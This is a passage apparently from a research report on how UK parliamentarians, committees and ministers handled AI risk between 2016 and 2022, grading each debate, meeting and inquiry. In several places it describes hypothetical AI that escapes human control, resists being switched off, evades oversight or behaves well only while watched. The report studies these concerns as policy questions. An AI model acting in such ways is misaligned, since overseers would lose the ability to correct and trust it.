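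Henley's answer to Browne was the most direct but the least satisfactory. He thought Browne was asking the government for an inquiry, but Browne had wanted the House itself to hold one. On weapons, Henley said the government continued "to engage across government and internationally", and he did not want to go much further than that. He did not mention the definition, although Clement-Jones had also asked about it. According to UNA-UK, Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill in November 2021 requiring a review of AI in weapons.

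Henley said nothing about AGI, machines that game their goals, or whether people could lose control of AI. None of the peers who had talked about machines surpassing people had asked him for the government's view. Rees, who was best placed to ask, had used his one question on the funding of carers, which Henley did not answer. Henley also ignored the question about DeepMind's health business, mentioning the company only as one of the big names based in Britain, so his silence on a point is weak evidence that he or his officials thought it foolish.

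## The all-party group for future generations and its 2018 meeting on AI safety

Four months before the Lords debate of November 2018, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations hosted a meeting in Parliament, chaired by Lord Rees. Nick Bostrom argued there for the concern that Rees barely mentioned in the debate. CSER housed the group's secretariat, so the group was at least as likely as any other body at Westminster to take up the subject and keep working on it.

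### A student project

The idea for the group came from three members of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that CSER had helped to start in 2016. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan compared how other countries represent people not yet born. They made seven recommendations for Britain, the first of which was an all-party group. *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), an article from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), describes their paper. The paper went beyond the usual environmental and social questions to "existential and catastrophic risks", in which the students included pandemics, geo-engineering and AI. They also wanted every new law to carry an assessment of long-term risks, and eventually wanted a joint select committee on future generations.

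Accounts differ on who founded the group. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2018) credited Cambridge students. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge submission to a national assessment of research, credits CSER's researchers, working with MPs and peers. CSER had earlier called it the first group of its kind that parliamentarians had founded, as far as it knew. The students and researchers supplied the idea and the labour, and the parliamentarians served as officers. At the first meeting, in October 2017, members elected two Labour MPs, Daniel Zeichner as chair and Bambos Charalambous as vice-chair. Rees and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan also became officers.

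Simon Beard of CSER raised AI in a talk that day. He said it was hard to regulate because its true potential might remain unknown for many years, but that people were well placed to influence its development now. Developers were already discussing how to make it safe, and he thought regulators could learn much more from that discussion.

The group held its public launch on 22 January 2018, by which time 17 other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner. Angus Hanton, a co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, a charity that defends the interests of younger and future generations, attended. According to Hanton, Rees said that new technology and humanity's destructive power had made the interests of future generations more important than ever, and that the technological risks were biological, cyber and from AI. Hanton reported nothing more about AI. Rees also doubted that politicians would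 lead the way, and expected change only from a large public movement, as had happened with gay rights.

David Runciman, the head of Cambridge's politics department, sympathised but saw a difficulty. A democracy gives power to people alive today, most of whom prefer their benefits now. He thought that anyone who sought consensus on the matter would be drowned out, because the most important decisions are always the most contentious. His argument also applied to the all-party group, which depends on members of different parties agreeing.

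### "How do we make AI safe for humans?"

The APPG for Future Generations almost certainly held its meeting on AI on 19 July 2018. The group's own account, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, gives the year as 2017, but the group was not founded until three months after that date. CSER gives the day as Thursday 19 July, and 19 July fell on a Thursday in 2018. The meeting was part of a series on managing technological risk that also covered biotechnology, nuclear risks and environmental resources. The all-party group on AI co-hosted it, although that group had decided the year before to consider only narrow AI.

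Rees asked the audience to forget that AI was in the news and imagine how it would look from the 22nd century, which some in the room might live to see. Four speakers followed.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had been deputy chief technology officer at the White House under Barack Obama. He thought AI would most likely remain a collection of narrow systems, each competent in one domain such as driving or chess. He expected progress to be roughly linear, though possibly dramatic, without an "intelligence explosion" in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Future generations would experience a series of small shocks as machines took over one domain after another, while people continued to coordinate the systems and build new ones.

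He therefore wanted policy-makers to redirect three fears. People might lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure, not because machines would seize it. People would use machines to attack each other, with autonomous weapons and in cyber warfare, but machines would not attack people of their own accord. The oppression to worry about was that of governments and others who build machines for surveillance and social control. Felten thus took passive loss of control seriously but rejected superintelligence as its cause.

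He advised experimenting with AI's present problems while they were still growing slowly, because he saw no other way to learn how to handle the larger ones that would come later. This is sensible if his forecast is right, but a sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave no time to learn from small mistakes. Neither account of the evening records what he would have done in that case.

Joanna Bryson, who taught AI at the University of Bath and also worked at Felten's Princeton centre, didn't expect an intelligence explosion either, but she did not share his view that AI would always stay within separate domains. She doubted that any intelligence was more general than the application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, which machines could already apply. Machines were limited instead by physics, because running any algorithm takes time, space and energy. People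 who forget this, she argued, credit intelligence with powers that no real system could have. This need for physical resources also explains why progress in AI has depended at least as much on faster computers as on new theory.

Bryson's argument counts against the possibility of a mind growing without limit on a single machine overnight, but it doesn't establish where the limit lies. Bostrom's case requires only that a system could become much more capable than the people supervising it, which could happen well within physical limits.

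Most of her talk was about how AI would affect people. She said it would make individual skill and expertise matter less, which would make workers more interchangeable and increase inequality. It would also push local concerns down the political agenda, and she thought a universal basic income would make this worse by further eroding the importance of individuals and their communities. She concluded that people and companies should remain responsible for every AI product, because the justice system can reward and deter human beings but not machines. She also said the law should not reduce a company's liability on the grounds that it could neither predict nor maintain the system it built. Lord Reid made a very similar case in the Lords that November.

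Bostrom disagreed with both of them and thought there was a very real chance that a superior general AI would emerge within a few decades. He pointed out that much of the recent excitement was about systems that could handle a wider range of problems than before. With deep learning, an algorithm learns from raw data, so people no longer need to break a problem into parts and write rules for each. Felten could have accepted all this and still called the results a growing number of narrow systems. He and Bostrom disagreed about whether systems that handle a wider range of problems will eventually become general.

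Bostrom and Felten were also answering slightly different questions. Felten described the most likely course of events, and in the group's account Bostrom added that people who think general AI is unlikely should still not ignore the risk. Both could be right, and a legislator who accepted Felten's forecast would still have to decide how much to spend in case it was wrong.

According to Bostrom, policy-makers faced three challenges.

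- The first was what he called the control problem, or how to ensure that an algorithm goes on doing what its makers intended however powerful it becomes. If people could not solve it, he thought it virtually certain that such systems would sooner or later harm humanity. It was by now an established academic field, but he considered its funding much too low.
- The second was global coordination. People have a long record of turning inventions into weapons and instruments of oppression, and he was frightened by the idea of companies and countries racing each other to develop AI for geopolitical advantage.
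- The third was the harm that people might do to AI. Most people accept that a laboratory mouse can suffer, but nobody had criteria for when a digital mind might deserve similar concern. Without them, he said, people might commit moral atrocities unwittingly.

The first and third challenges are in tension, since the more a machine's interests matter, the harder it is to justify keeping it permanently under human control. Neither account records whether anyone raised this.

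Shahar Avin of CSER spoke last and did not favour any of the other speakers' concerns over the rest. He said there was no single set of risks from AI. The risks could be near or distant, and could come from the technology or from its misuse. Some harms arose from large systems, such as the world economy, without any one person or machine being to blame. He suggested four levels at which governments might act.

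| Level | Avin's assessment |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Regulation is very unlikely to work, because ideas spread |
| Hardware | Much easier to regulate, because countries hold unequal shares of it, but little is known about how people use it |
| Data | Already a subject of public debate, and governments could do better |
| Talent | The ordinary business of government, through education and employment |

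Avin was pessimistic about regulating algorithms and didn't think a regulator could make researchers withhold their work, so the Cambridge researchers' proposal to the Lords committee that some AI research should go unpublished would have to rely on voluntary restraint. Bryson's argument that intelligence depends on physical resources supported him on hardware, since it implies that whoever controls the computers has some control over AI. Avin also said that too little was known about how people used computing power. This was the easiest point at the meeting for a parliamentarian to act on, because any member could have asked a minister what the government knew.

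According to the group's account, he criticised the government's approach to talent, saying that when it thought about AI education and jobs at all, it focused on industrial strategy and growth and paid little attention to teaching people about risk. Lord Henley's reply in November supported this criticism.

### Who came, and what followed

Rees is the only parliamentarian either account names. Neither gives an attendance figure, lists the members present or reports any discussion after the talks. Some members of the two host groups may well have come, but it is unclear which, or whether anyone in the audience was new to these arguments.

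There is no record of the meeting leading to a question to ministers, a letter or an amendment. Beard later wrote a report on the findings of the whole five-event series. The University of Cambridge's list of the group's effects on policy includes advice to civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, without giving the subject, and mentions of the group in parliamentary debates. The AI meeting appears there only as part of the series. Lord Browne quoted Avin in the November debate, but only about weapons.

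The July meeting is therefore graded *mentioned*. Bostrom called for more funding for research on control, but he was a guest. Rees, the one member known to have taken part, asked people to think about the next century and made no request of the government.

### Paid staff and other priorities

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon became its first paid staff. Lord Bird became co-chair in February 2019, and Charalambous later succeeded Zeichner as chair. Natasha Brian joined the staff in May 2020.

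*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the group's costs for the 13 months from June 2020 to June 2021 at about £63,500, which paid for roughly 1.7 full-time staff. Brian earned £32,000 a year, and Hilton cut his hours at the end of 2020 mainly because money was short. The funding came from two charitable funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund draws on the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and often give priority to preventing human extinction. Over the period, the group's membership rose from 80 to 108, or about 7.5% of all MPs and peers. The median event drew 13 parliamentarians.

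The group's stated mission included helping parliamentarians to see that the government was "effectively addressing existential and catastrophic risks", but Brian and Hilton don't mention AI in their account of the year's research, events and campaigns. They estimate that a quarter of staff time went on the campaign for Lord Bird's Bill and an eighth on a paper about what Covid-19 had shown about Britain's handling of risk. Charalambous and the Conservative Graham Stuart wrote forewords to the paper, and 23 parliamentarians attended its launch in February 2021. The following month the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment, and the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for his contribution. Brian and Hilton thought there was about a one in three chance that the review would have happened anyway, and suspected that they had succeeded easily because officials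 were already planning something similar.

The group's sponsors do not appear to have set its agenda. Its funders and academic partners counted AI among the gravest dangers, but its only recorded meeting devoted to the subject took place when unpaid students were running the group. Brian and Hilton's advice to others in their line of work suggests why. They recommended pushing on "doors that will open if pushed" and warned against policies that were impossible in the current climate. During the pandemic, ministers were ready to hear about emergency planning, so a staff of fewer than two had good reason to work on that and little reason to expect a minister to welcome a conversation about superintelligence.

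The group could also have used parliamentary questions more. By June 2021 it had seven MPs willing to put them to ministers on its behalf, but the staff noted that they rarely submitted any.

### Lord Bird's Bill

The group's largest campaign was for the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a private member's bill based on a Welsh Act of 2015. Bird said the campaign existed because of CSER, and CSER researchers advised on the drafting. But his own reasons came from 25 years of helping homeless people, which had led him to conclude that he should have been preventing homelessness. In his opening speeches in both main debates on the Bill, he talked about poverty, housing and the closure of mental hospitals, but not about extinction or technology.

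The first version of the bill, from January 2020, would have made public bodies assess how their policies affect future generations and appointed a commissioner to watch over them. It also provided for a report on future trends and risks, which Lord Crisp, a crossbencher, thought might become either a token exercise or a regular chance for Parliament to discuss the big picture. A redrafted version of May 2021 replaced the commissioner with a commission and required a "futures and forecasting report". It would also have made the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, publish a risk assessment. That month Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat and a vice-chair of the group, told the Commons that such an Act would oblige governments to publish, after every general election, a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. Her remarks, which the group's staff had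 helped to draft, mentioned "risks from future technologies" but did not name AI.

The 25-year assessment was the Bill's most important provision for this subject. An assessment written in 2021 would have run to 2046, reaching into the decade in which surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt quoted to MPs put even odds on human-level AI. The officials who wrote it would at least have had to decide whether to include that possibility, and members could have asked them about it.

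Peers first debated the Bill on Friday 13 March 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading. The transcript is in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020). Two of the 21 speakers, both Labour peers, brought up AI. Lord Howarth of Newport doubted that democracies could deal with "looming existential risks", among which he listed AI and "our technological ingenuity far exceeding our wisdom". He cited *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on such risks, for the point that the catastrophes people now foresee are mostly of their own making. But his list also included austerity, debt, mass migration and child poverty, which are serious but do not threaten the survival of the species, and his speech did not present AI as a different class of risk.

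Lord Giddens took up the remark. He called AI a huge part of the future and said that its trajectory was "essentially unknown and very difficult to calculate". He thought this was a reason to plan for the long term, as the Bill proposed. In November 2018 he had told the House that general AI would never happen. He didn't mention that earlier view, but he could not consistently hold it while calling the trajectory unknown. He also said that the opportunities of the age were at least as great as its risks, and gave the example of AI helping scientists to analyse a virus.

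Rees spoke directly after Howarth but did not respond to the mention of AI. He asked for changes to the Treasury's rules on discounting, under which officials give less weight to benefits the further off they are, and for a national risk register that covered a longer period. He compared spending on distant global threats to paying an insurance premium. Officials who acted on these requests might eventually have considered AI.

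Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister, said that Howarth had "slightly depressed me at the start, with his long catalogue of great risks". He agreed with Howarth's doubts about the commissioner's powers and the role of the courts, and replied to Giddens that too rigid an approach could lead to missed opportunities. He did not mention AI. He said that the government could not support the Bill as it stood because it had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties.

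Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021) reproduces the main debate on the redrafted Bill, held on 25 June 2021. More than 30 peers spoke, and none named AI. Browne, who had warned the House about autonomous weapons in 2018, talked about policing, inequality and domestic abuse. The Conservative Lord Flight argued that the biggest events, such as Covid-19, always come as a surprise and can rarely be planned for. If he was right, there was little point in a forecasting report. But pandemics are a poor example, because another Conservative, Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth, reminded the House that a government exercise in 2016 had revealed a shortage of ventilators and that nobody had acted on it.

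True objected more fully this time. He argued that a commission whose members served for seven years might entrench one view of the future, when reconciling different views was Parliament's job. He also said it might let departments "off the hook, by outsourcing the thinking". The second objection is fair for housing or public health, where a department already has a duty to think ahead, but weaker for superintelligence, which was no department's particular responsibility.

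Howarth's speech is graded *mentioned*. Giddens's speech gets the same grade, though less certainly, because he spoke of AI's uncertain course without saying what might go wrong. The Bill proposed action on long-term risks in general, but nobody who spoke for it in the Lords asked for action on AI, so the group's whole record is also graded *mentioned*.

In June 2021 Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour supporter of the Bill, predicted that the minister would offer "lovely words of comfort" and that the Commons would never find time for it. The Lords passed it in February 2022, and it reached the Commons on 8 February, sponsored there by the Conservative MP Simon Fell (UK Parliament, 2022). It went no further, and in July Bird reintroduced it in the Lords.

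## The Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2020–2022

Lord Bird's Bill would have added a 25-year risk assessment to the shorter-range one that the government already compiled. On 15 October 2020, seven months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine the existing system. Its remit covered "disruptive national hazards", which allowed the peers to include AI.

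Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, a Conservative, chaired the committee. Its other 11 members included Lord Rees, Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, who had all spoken in the AI debate of November 2018. As a member, Rees could question witnesses and help write recommendations, which he could not do in that debate. The committee held 29 evidence sessions with 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. Its case studies included AI, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries.

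### How the national assessment worked

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee's final report, describes the National Security Risk Assessment, which the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat oversees every two years. The 2019 edition included about 130 risks.

1. Each government department looked for risks within its own area of policy.
2. For each risk, the department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely.
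3. After outside experts had reviewed the scenario, the department scored its likelihood and its impact from one to five. Each extra point stood for a tenfold increase.
4. Scientific advisers and ministers approved the result, and one department took responsibility for preparing for each risk.

Officials decided which risks to include based on how likely each was to happen in the next two years. The government classified the full document and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

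Superintelligence was a poor fit from the first step, since it belonged to no department's area of policy.

### The hearing of 13 January 2021

The committee questioned four witnesses about technology. Simon Beard, who had spoken at the first meeting of the all-party group for future generations, represented CSER. Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, Caroline Gorski ran the data business of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

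According to the House of Lords transcript *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), Thornhill began by recommending Rees's book *On the Future* as the starting point for any discussion of technological dangers. He was most worried about how technologies might combine, and wondered whether science-fiction writers would be better guides to this than policy analysts. In 2016 and 2018, members and witnesses had mostly brought up science fiction as a reason to change the subject, but Arbuthnot took the suggestion seriously. He said the committee would question some of these writers and asked Thornhill to propose questions for them.

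Lord O'Shaughnessy, a Conservative, asked which technological risks the national assessment missed. Cave replied that the assessment picked out two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation, presumably because they were distinct and new. He thought AI was different, a general technology like steam or electricity. A committee on the risks of steam 200 years earlier might have worked out how to stop engines exploding, but it would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, rapid urban growth and the creation of a new working class. He wanted the government to start with a few outcomes it hoped to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, civil unrest or the failure of democracy, and then ask how AI might make each more likely.

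Cave also objected that the assessment mixed causes with outcomes. A flood is an outcome, but a cyberattack is a cause that may or may not do much damage. Giving each risk to one department was good for accountability, he said, but it encouraged departments to work separately.

Beard had four criticisms of his own:

- The assessment covered only the immediate future, whereas technological risks need action now even though they will take years to reach their full extent.
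- Officials treated risks as events that arrive from outside.
- They gave a lot of attention to attacks, less to accidents, and very little to systemic risks, which come from the way that parts of a society depend on one another.
- Secrecy protected the document from the scrutiny that academic work on risk receives.

He later gave an example of the first. When the Ministry of Defence bought new technology, it assessed the risks under current conditions but did not consider how the equipment would interact with other technologies 10, 20 or 30 years later.

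Browne then declared an interest as a visiting researcher at CSER. He asked about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers, probably working for a state, broke into organisations with some of the world's best cybersecurity. Clement-Jones asked whether existing regulators could keep up with new technology.

Gorski came closest to discussing control. In December 2020 Rolls-Royce had published the Aletheia Framework, a set of checks it first developed for robots that inspect engine parts. She called an AI system trustworthy if its developers can show that it behaves as they expect throughout its life, by managing its inputs, knowing what its outputs should be, and watching for "algorithmic drift" as it learns. She also pointed out that a system can do appalling things by following its programmers' instructions exactly, which can happen when its goal is badly stated.

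Keeping an AI system to its expected behaviour is a modest version of the control problem that Bostrom had described to the all-party group in 2018. The Rolls-Royce method works when someone can recognise a correct answer, as a human inspector can with an engine part. It is less reassuring for a system that is more capable than its inspectors or that behaves well because they are watching. Gorski told the peers that public discussion of AI was not yet mature enough for proper questions about safety and had to mature quickly. None of the peers asked whether her framework would work for more powerful systems.

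Lord Triesman, a former Labour minister, asked how well people understood AI. Cave described a survey, conducted with the BBC, in which about 1,000 people explained AI as they would to a friend. About 40% gave a fairly accurate answer, 25% talked about robots, and 12% gave an emotional response such as "Scary robots". He said the AI of the time was much closer to what people used to call big data than to the Terminator.

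In the same exchange, Thornhill made the session's only reference to "the existential risks posed by AI". He was explaining that the disagreement among experts, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley at one end of the spectrum and Rodney Brooks at the other, gets lost in public debate. Rees had cited Brooks in a similar way in 2018. No one asked Thornhill which expert had the better argument, or what a government should do while they disagreed.

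Rees spoke next and also asked about misuse. "Looking somewhat ahead in AI", he asked whether it would lead to an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders, and whether widespread expertise would make attacks worse. Beard said that such a race had been going on for 30 or 40 years, and that AI was increasingly good at exploiting the weakest part of any system, the people. No one in the session mentioned AGI, superintelligence or loss of control by name. Early on, Cave had warned that using AI in hospitals and the energy grid might make them "more opaque and difficult to oversee", which is close to passive loss of control. Arbuthnot said that questions about AI would come later, but when they did, no peer returned to this point.

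At the end, each witness proposed one recommendation. Beard said that engineers should treat safety as part of what building AI means, just as his father had built bridges and never described them as "non-collapsing bridges". Lord Mair, an engineer, said "amen to that". But bridge builders have a well-tested theory of what makes a bridge stand up. Minutes earlier, Beard had compared educating people about AI to teaching everyone quantum mechanics in 1930, when scientists did not yet really understand it.

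### What a two-year window does to a distant risk

Beard's first criticism is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented. Suppose that in 2021 officials put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within 30 years at one in 20, and assumed that it would kill everyone in Britain, about 67 million people. Nobody has yet built a system that could do this, so most of the danger lies towards the end of the period. If only a hundredth of it falls in the first two years, the chance in that window is:

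0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

By comparison, a hypothetical flood has a one in 20 chance of happening within two years and would kill 1,000 people. In this example, the scales give it four points for likelihood and four for impact, and an impact score of five means 10,000 deaths or more.

| | Flood | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within two years | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 2 |
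| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 67 million |
| Impact score | 4 | 5 |
| Total score | 8 | 7 |
| Chance multiplied by deaths | 50 | 33,500 |

Each point stands for a factor of ten, so adding the scores roughly multiplies likelihood by impact. On these scores, the flood looks ten times as serious as loss of control, but by the figures in the last row, loss of control is 670 times as serious as the flood. If officials also left out risks less likely than one in 1,000, loss of control would not be on the list.

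A longer window would remove only part of the distortion. Over 30 years, the chance of loss of control rises to one in 20 and its likelihood score to four. But the chance of at least one such flood also rises, to about 54%, which scores five, so both risks total nine. The impact scale causes the rest of the distortion because it stops at five, giving 10,000 deaths the same score as 67 million.

The government repeats the assessment every two years, so officials could add the risk when it came closer. That leaves enough time for dangers a country can prepare for in two years, perhaps by buying protective equipment. But in 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt told MPs that few people were even researching how to trust a system that changes itself. If that research takes 15 years, officials would have to add the risk long before it was two years away.

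A better objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is one in 20. Estimates from Russell and Brooks would probably differ by more than a factor of ten, and so by more than a whole point on the scale. Beard himself told the peers that trained forecasters can make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but that there is no real evidence that anyone is better than anyone else beyond that. A 30-year likelihood score would therefore be little more than an opinion. That justifies leaving out the score, but not the risk. Officials could still describe what might happen, how long preparation would take and which signs would show that the danger was growing. Horizon-scanning as Beard described it, in which people with very different knowledge use a structured process to agree on priorities, would suit this better than a five-point scale.

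### Should AI have its own entry?

Even with a longer window, officials would have had to decide whether to list advanced AI as a separate risk. Cave thought they should not, and the pandemic offered some support for his view. Beard told the committee that a biosecurity strategy had recommended general preparations against many diseases, such as stockpiling protective equipment, but that policy had followed the national assessment, which singled out influenza. An entry for AI might likewise direct attention to one scenario at the expense of the rest. Speaking about resilience in general, Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor at Warwick, similarly warned the committee that planning too closely for specified dangers can leave a country less able to cope with others.

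Cave seems right about most of what AI does. Its effects on jobs, elections and hospitals should be considered alongside the other causes of trouble in those areas, and a single department could not sensibly be responsible for all of them.

His argument is weaker on loss of control. In his steam example, people caused the harms by using engines to build factories and fight wars. The concern about superintelligence is that a machine might resist being switched off, which no steam engine ever did. Officials can also list a specific failure of a general technology. Electricity is as general as AI, and in 2018 the government named a national blackout among the most serious hazards facing the country.

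Cave's own distinction between causes and outcomes also supports an entry. AI is a cause, but loss of control is an outcome, so officials could list it beside the collapse of infrastructure and civil unrest without abandoning his method. Security officials have since come to treat loss of control as a danger in its own right. A later question to ministers, reproduced by the House of Lords Library, cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

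The main practical benefit of an entry is that a particular minister has to prepare for the risk. Under Cave's scheme, every department could advise on AI without having to ask whether people could keep control of it. He told Clement-Jones that the Cabinet Office already had oversight and that the problem was largely coordination, but departments can't coordinate on a danger that none of them has noticed.

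The committee knew that listing a risk does not guarantee good preparation. In the Lords debate on its report on 12 January 2023, Arbuthnot recalled that officials had ranked a pandemic in the highest tier of risks but had said that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths (House of Lords, 2023). By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. A department asked to write a "reasonable" worst case for AI might have chosen something equally mild, such as a faulty trading algorithm, and considered the subject dealt with. Outside researchers could not challenge an entry without seeing it, so a new entry would be much less useful while the assessment stayed secret.

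On balance, the government should have had an entry for loss of control and also followed Cave's advice on AI's other effects. The two proposals conflict only if that entry has to cover everything AI might do.

### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. The first three chapters mention AI twice. The introduction lists it among the case studies, and a later paragraph notes that the four January witnesses had stressed the value of international efforts against AI risks. The report has 11 boxes on subjects including climate change, severe space weather, biological security, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir, but none on AI.

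The peers defined extreme risks as "high-impact events" that would cause widespread damage. This definition is broad enough to include loss of control, although it keeps the word "events", which Beard had criticised. It also puts regional disasters in the same category as human extinction. The researchers Whittlestone and Hobson had offered the peers a classification that put global catastrophic and existential risks in their own categories, in *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*.

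The committee largely agreed with Beard about the system as a whole. In its summary, it found that the national assessment failed to account for long-term and interconnected risks and had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". Several of its recommendations would have made it easier to take loss of control over AI seriously, though the peers had other dangers in mind.

| Recommendation | What it could have meant for advanced AI |
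|---|---|
| An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer | A body able to commission a study that no department had a reason to write |
| Less secrecy and more outside challenge | Researchers could see whether AI was on the list and dispute the scenario |
| A spending target for resilience, and a move away from Treasury rules that favour short-term gains | A better case for paying now for research that might matter in decades |
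| More use of futures techniques, meaning structured ways of thinking about the long term | Officials would have a method for a subject with no past cases |
| A clear plan for international agreements and research | A place to raise a danger that one country cannot control alone |

Other parts of the report suit superintelligence less well. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting individual risks and more on general resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Resilience helps with floods and power cuts, but no country can recover from an existential catastrophe, so only prevention counts. The peers did favour prevention, which they called "significantly cheaper than cure". They also wanted a more "data driven" assessment, which could have made matters worse for superintelligence because, unlike floods, machines escaping human control have no historical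 record.

### Ministers and officials

Officials and ministers were discussing changes to the assessment before the committee reported. Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the peers that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". In March 2021 the government promised to review the assessment's methods as part of its wider review of security and foreign policy. The committee, which had seen one of the two classified versions, spoke privately to successive ministers Penny Mordaunt and Michael Ellis about possible amendments.

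These steps concerned method and came before the recommendations. Elsewhere, the government was treating new technology separately from risk. In June 2021 it announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy to scan for emerging technologies, and later that year it published a National AI Strategy. The House of Lords report, citing Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, noted that there were no plans to use the new office's findings in the national risk assessment. The officials most likely to notice a sudden advance in AI would therefore have had no regular way of getting it into the assessment.

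None of the recommendations in the table names AI, so ministers could accept or reject each one without taking a position on AI. Peers first debated the report 13 months after its publication. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) told the House that the country was "still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats", and began with its reliance on fragile global networks for food and other supplies.

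The inquiry barely qualifies for the grade *mentioned*. Thornhill, a journalist giving evidence, mentioned the existential risks of AI but did not call for action, and none of the peers at the hearing responded. The grade *set aside* does not apply because nobody raised the subject to dismiss it. Two committee members and one witness had ties to CSER, but they discussed cyberattacks in January 2021.

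## Questions to ministers, and what they answered

At the hearing of January 2021 the peers questioned academics, a business executive and a journalist, so nobody in government had to respond to what was said about AI. In questions and short debates on the floor of either House, by contrast, a minister replies on the spot or within a couple of weeks. Members asked ministers about AI in this way throughout the period, though few of the examples found for this report come close to discussing superintelligence, and the closest is also the earliest.

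### Lord Rees in April 2016

On 13 April 2016, during the dinner hour, the Lords debated a Deloitte report, *Technology and people: The great job-creating machine*. Lord Borwick, a Conservative, had asked the government for its assessment of the report. The debate could last 90 minutes, with about six for each speaker (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

In his speech in Parallel Parliament's *Technology and People* (2016), Lord Rees began with jobs, driverless cars and the low pay of carers, then said he would indulge himself by looking further ahead. He said a nuclear explosion is easier to create than to control, and the same might be true of an "intelligence explosion". He asked whether a machine with a mind of its own would stay docile or might "go rogue", and whether it could get into the internet and connected devices and use them to manipulate the outside world.

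This took up more than a third of the speech, a much larger share than in November 2018. He also told peers that the disagreements among experts were "basically about timescales", and that few doubted machines would surpass more and more human abilities, which he left out in 2018. So the Lords heard his bolder version two and a half years before it debated its own AI committee's report, too early to affect that debate.

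Even the bolder version lacked the part of the argument about goals. Rees explained how a machine might become powerful and how it might do damage, but the only reason he gave for why it would want to was that it might develop "a mind of its own". That sounds like a machine becoming conscious, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. Six weeks later, Graham Stringer's "Terminator" question to the Commons witnesses ran into trouble for much the same reason.

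Rees reported that some "AI pundits" wanted guidelines for responsible innovation, as in biotechnology, and that others thought the worry premature. He concluded that coping with the consequences of ever more capable machines "needs to be high on our agenda". The speech is graded *mentioned*, though it comes very close to *pressed*, because he asked for attention more than action and put no question about control to the minister. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, who replied for the government, was answering a question about job creation. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, she opened by noting that the discussion had covered some of the opportunities of advancing technology and, "rightly, some of the challenges".

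When the Lords debated the future of work in October 2017, Rees again began by asking whether the new machines would create jobs as earlier ones had, according to Parallel Parliament's *Future of Work Debate* (2017).

### What was searched

General web searches found no question to a minister from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned superintelligence, AGI, Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. This is weak evidence that nobody asked one, because the searches did not include Hansard's own search and could easily have missed a question that few people noticed. Without a Hansard search, there is also no yearly count here of how often superintelligence was mentioned compared with AI overall.

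Such a count would need careful search terms. Rees's speech of April 2016 is one of the fullest warnings of the period, but a search for "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "existential" would miss it because it uses none of those words. A search for "loss of control" would find a speech about biased algorithms, and a search for "AI" would find farming debates, where the letters can stand for avian influenza or artificial insemination. A word count would also give Lord Giddens's claim that general AI will never happen the same weight as Lord Reid's request for a law.

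### Questions about "risk" and "threat"

The questions found are about the risks of AI in general terms. Parallel Parliament identifies Lord Giddens as the speaker in the April 2018 exchange, which took place in the Lords chamber after a government statement on AI. The other six are written questions, reproduced without the askers' names or parties. Their wording shows which House they came from, because MPs address a Secretary of State and peers address the government as a whole. All the ministers were Conservatives.

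| Answered | What the member asked about | Asked by | Minister | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2017 | Helping companies to manage the risks of AI | An MP | Claire Perry | Points to new bodies |
| 22 March 2018 | The department's role in assessing "the level of threat" from AI | An MP | Margot James | Points to new bodies, then cyber security |
| 26 April 2018 | How the government will deal with AI's "risks and dangers" | Lord Giddens (Labour) | Lord Ashton of Hyde | Points to new bodies |
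| 19 September 2018 | Public perceptions of AI, and its ethical use | A peer | Lord Henley | Points to new bodies |
| 15 June 2021 | International safeguards on the development of AI | An MP | Matt Warman | Starts with growth, then lists international bodies |
| 21 June 2021 | Threats and opportunities for the digital department | An MP | Matt Warman | Points to guides and a review of bias |
| 21 June 2021 | Threats and opportunities for the business department | An MP | Amanda Solloway | Cites controls on its own spending |

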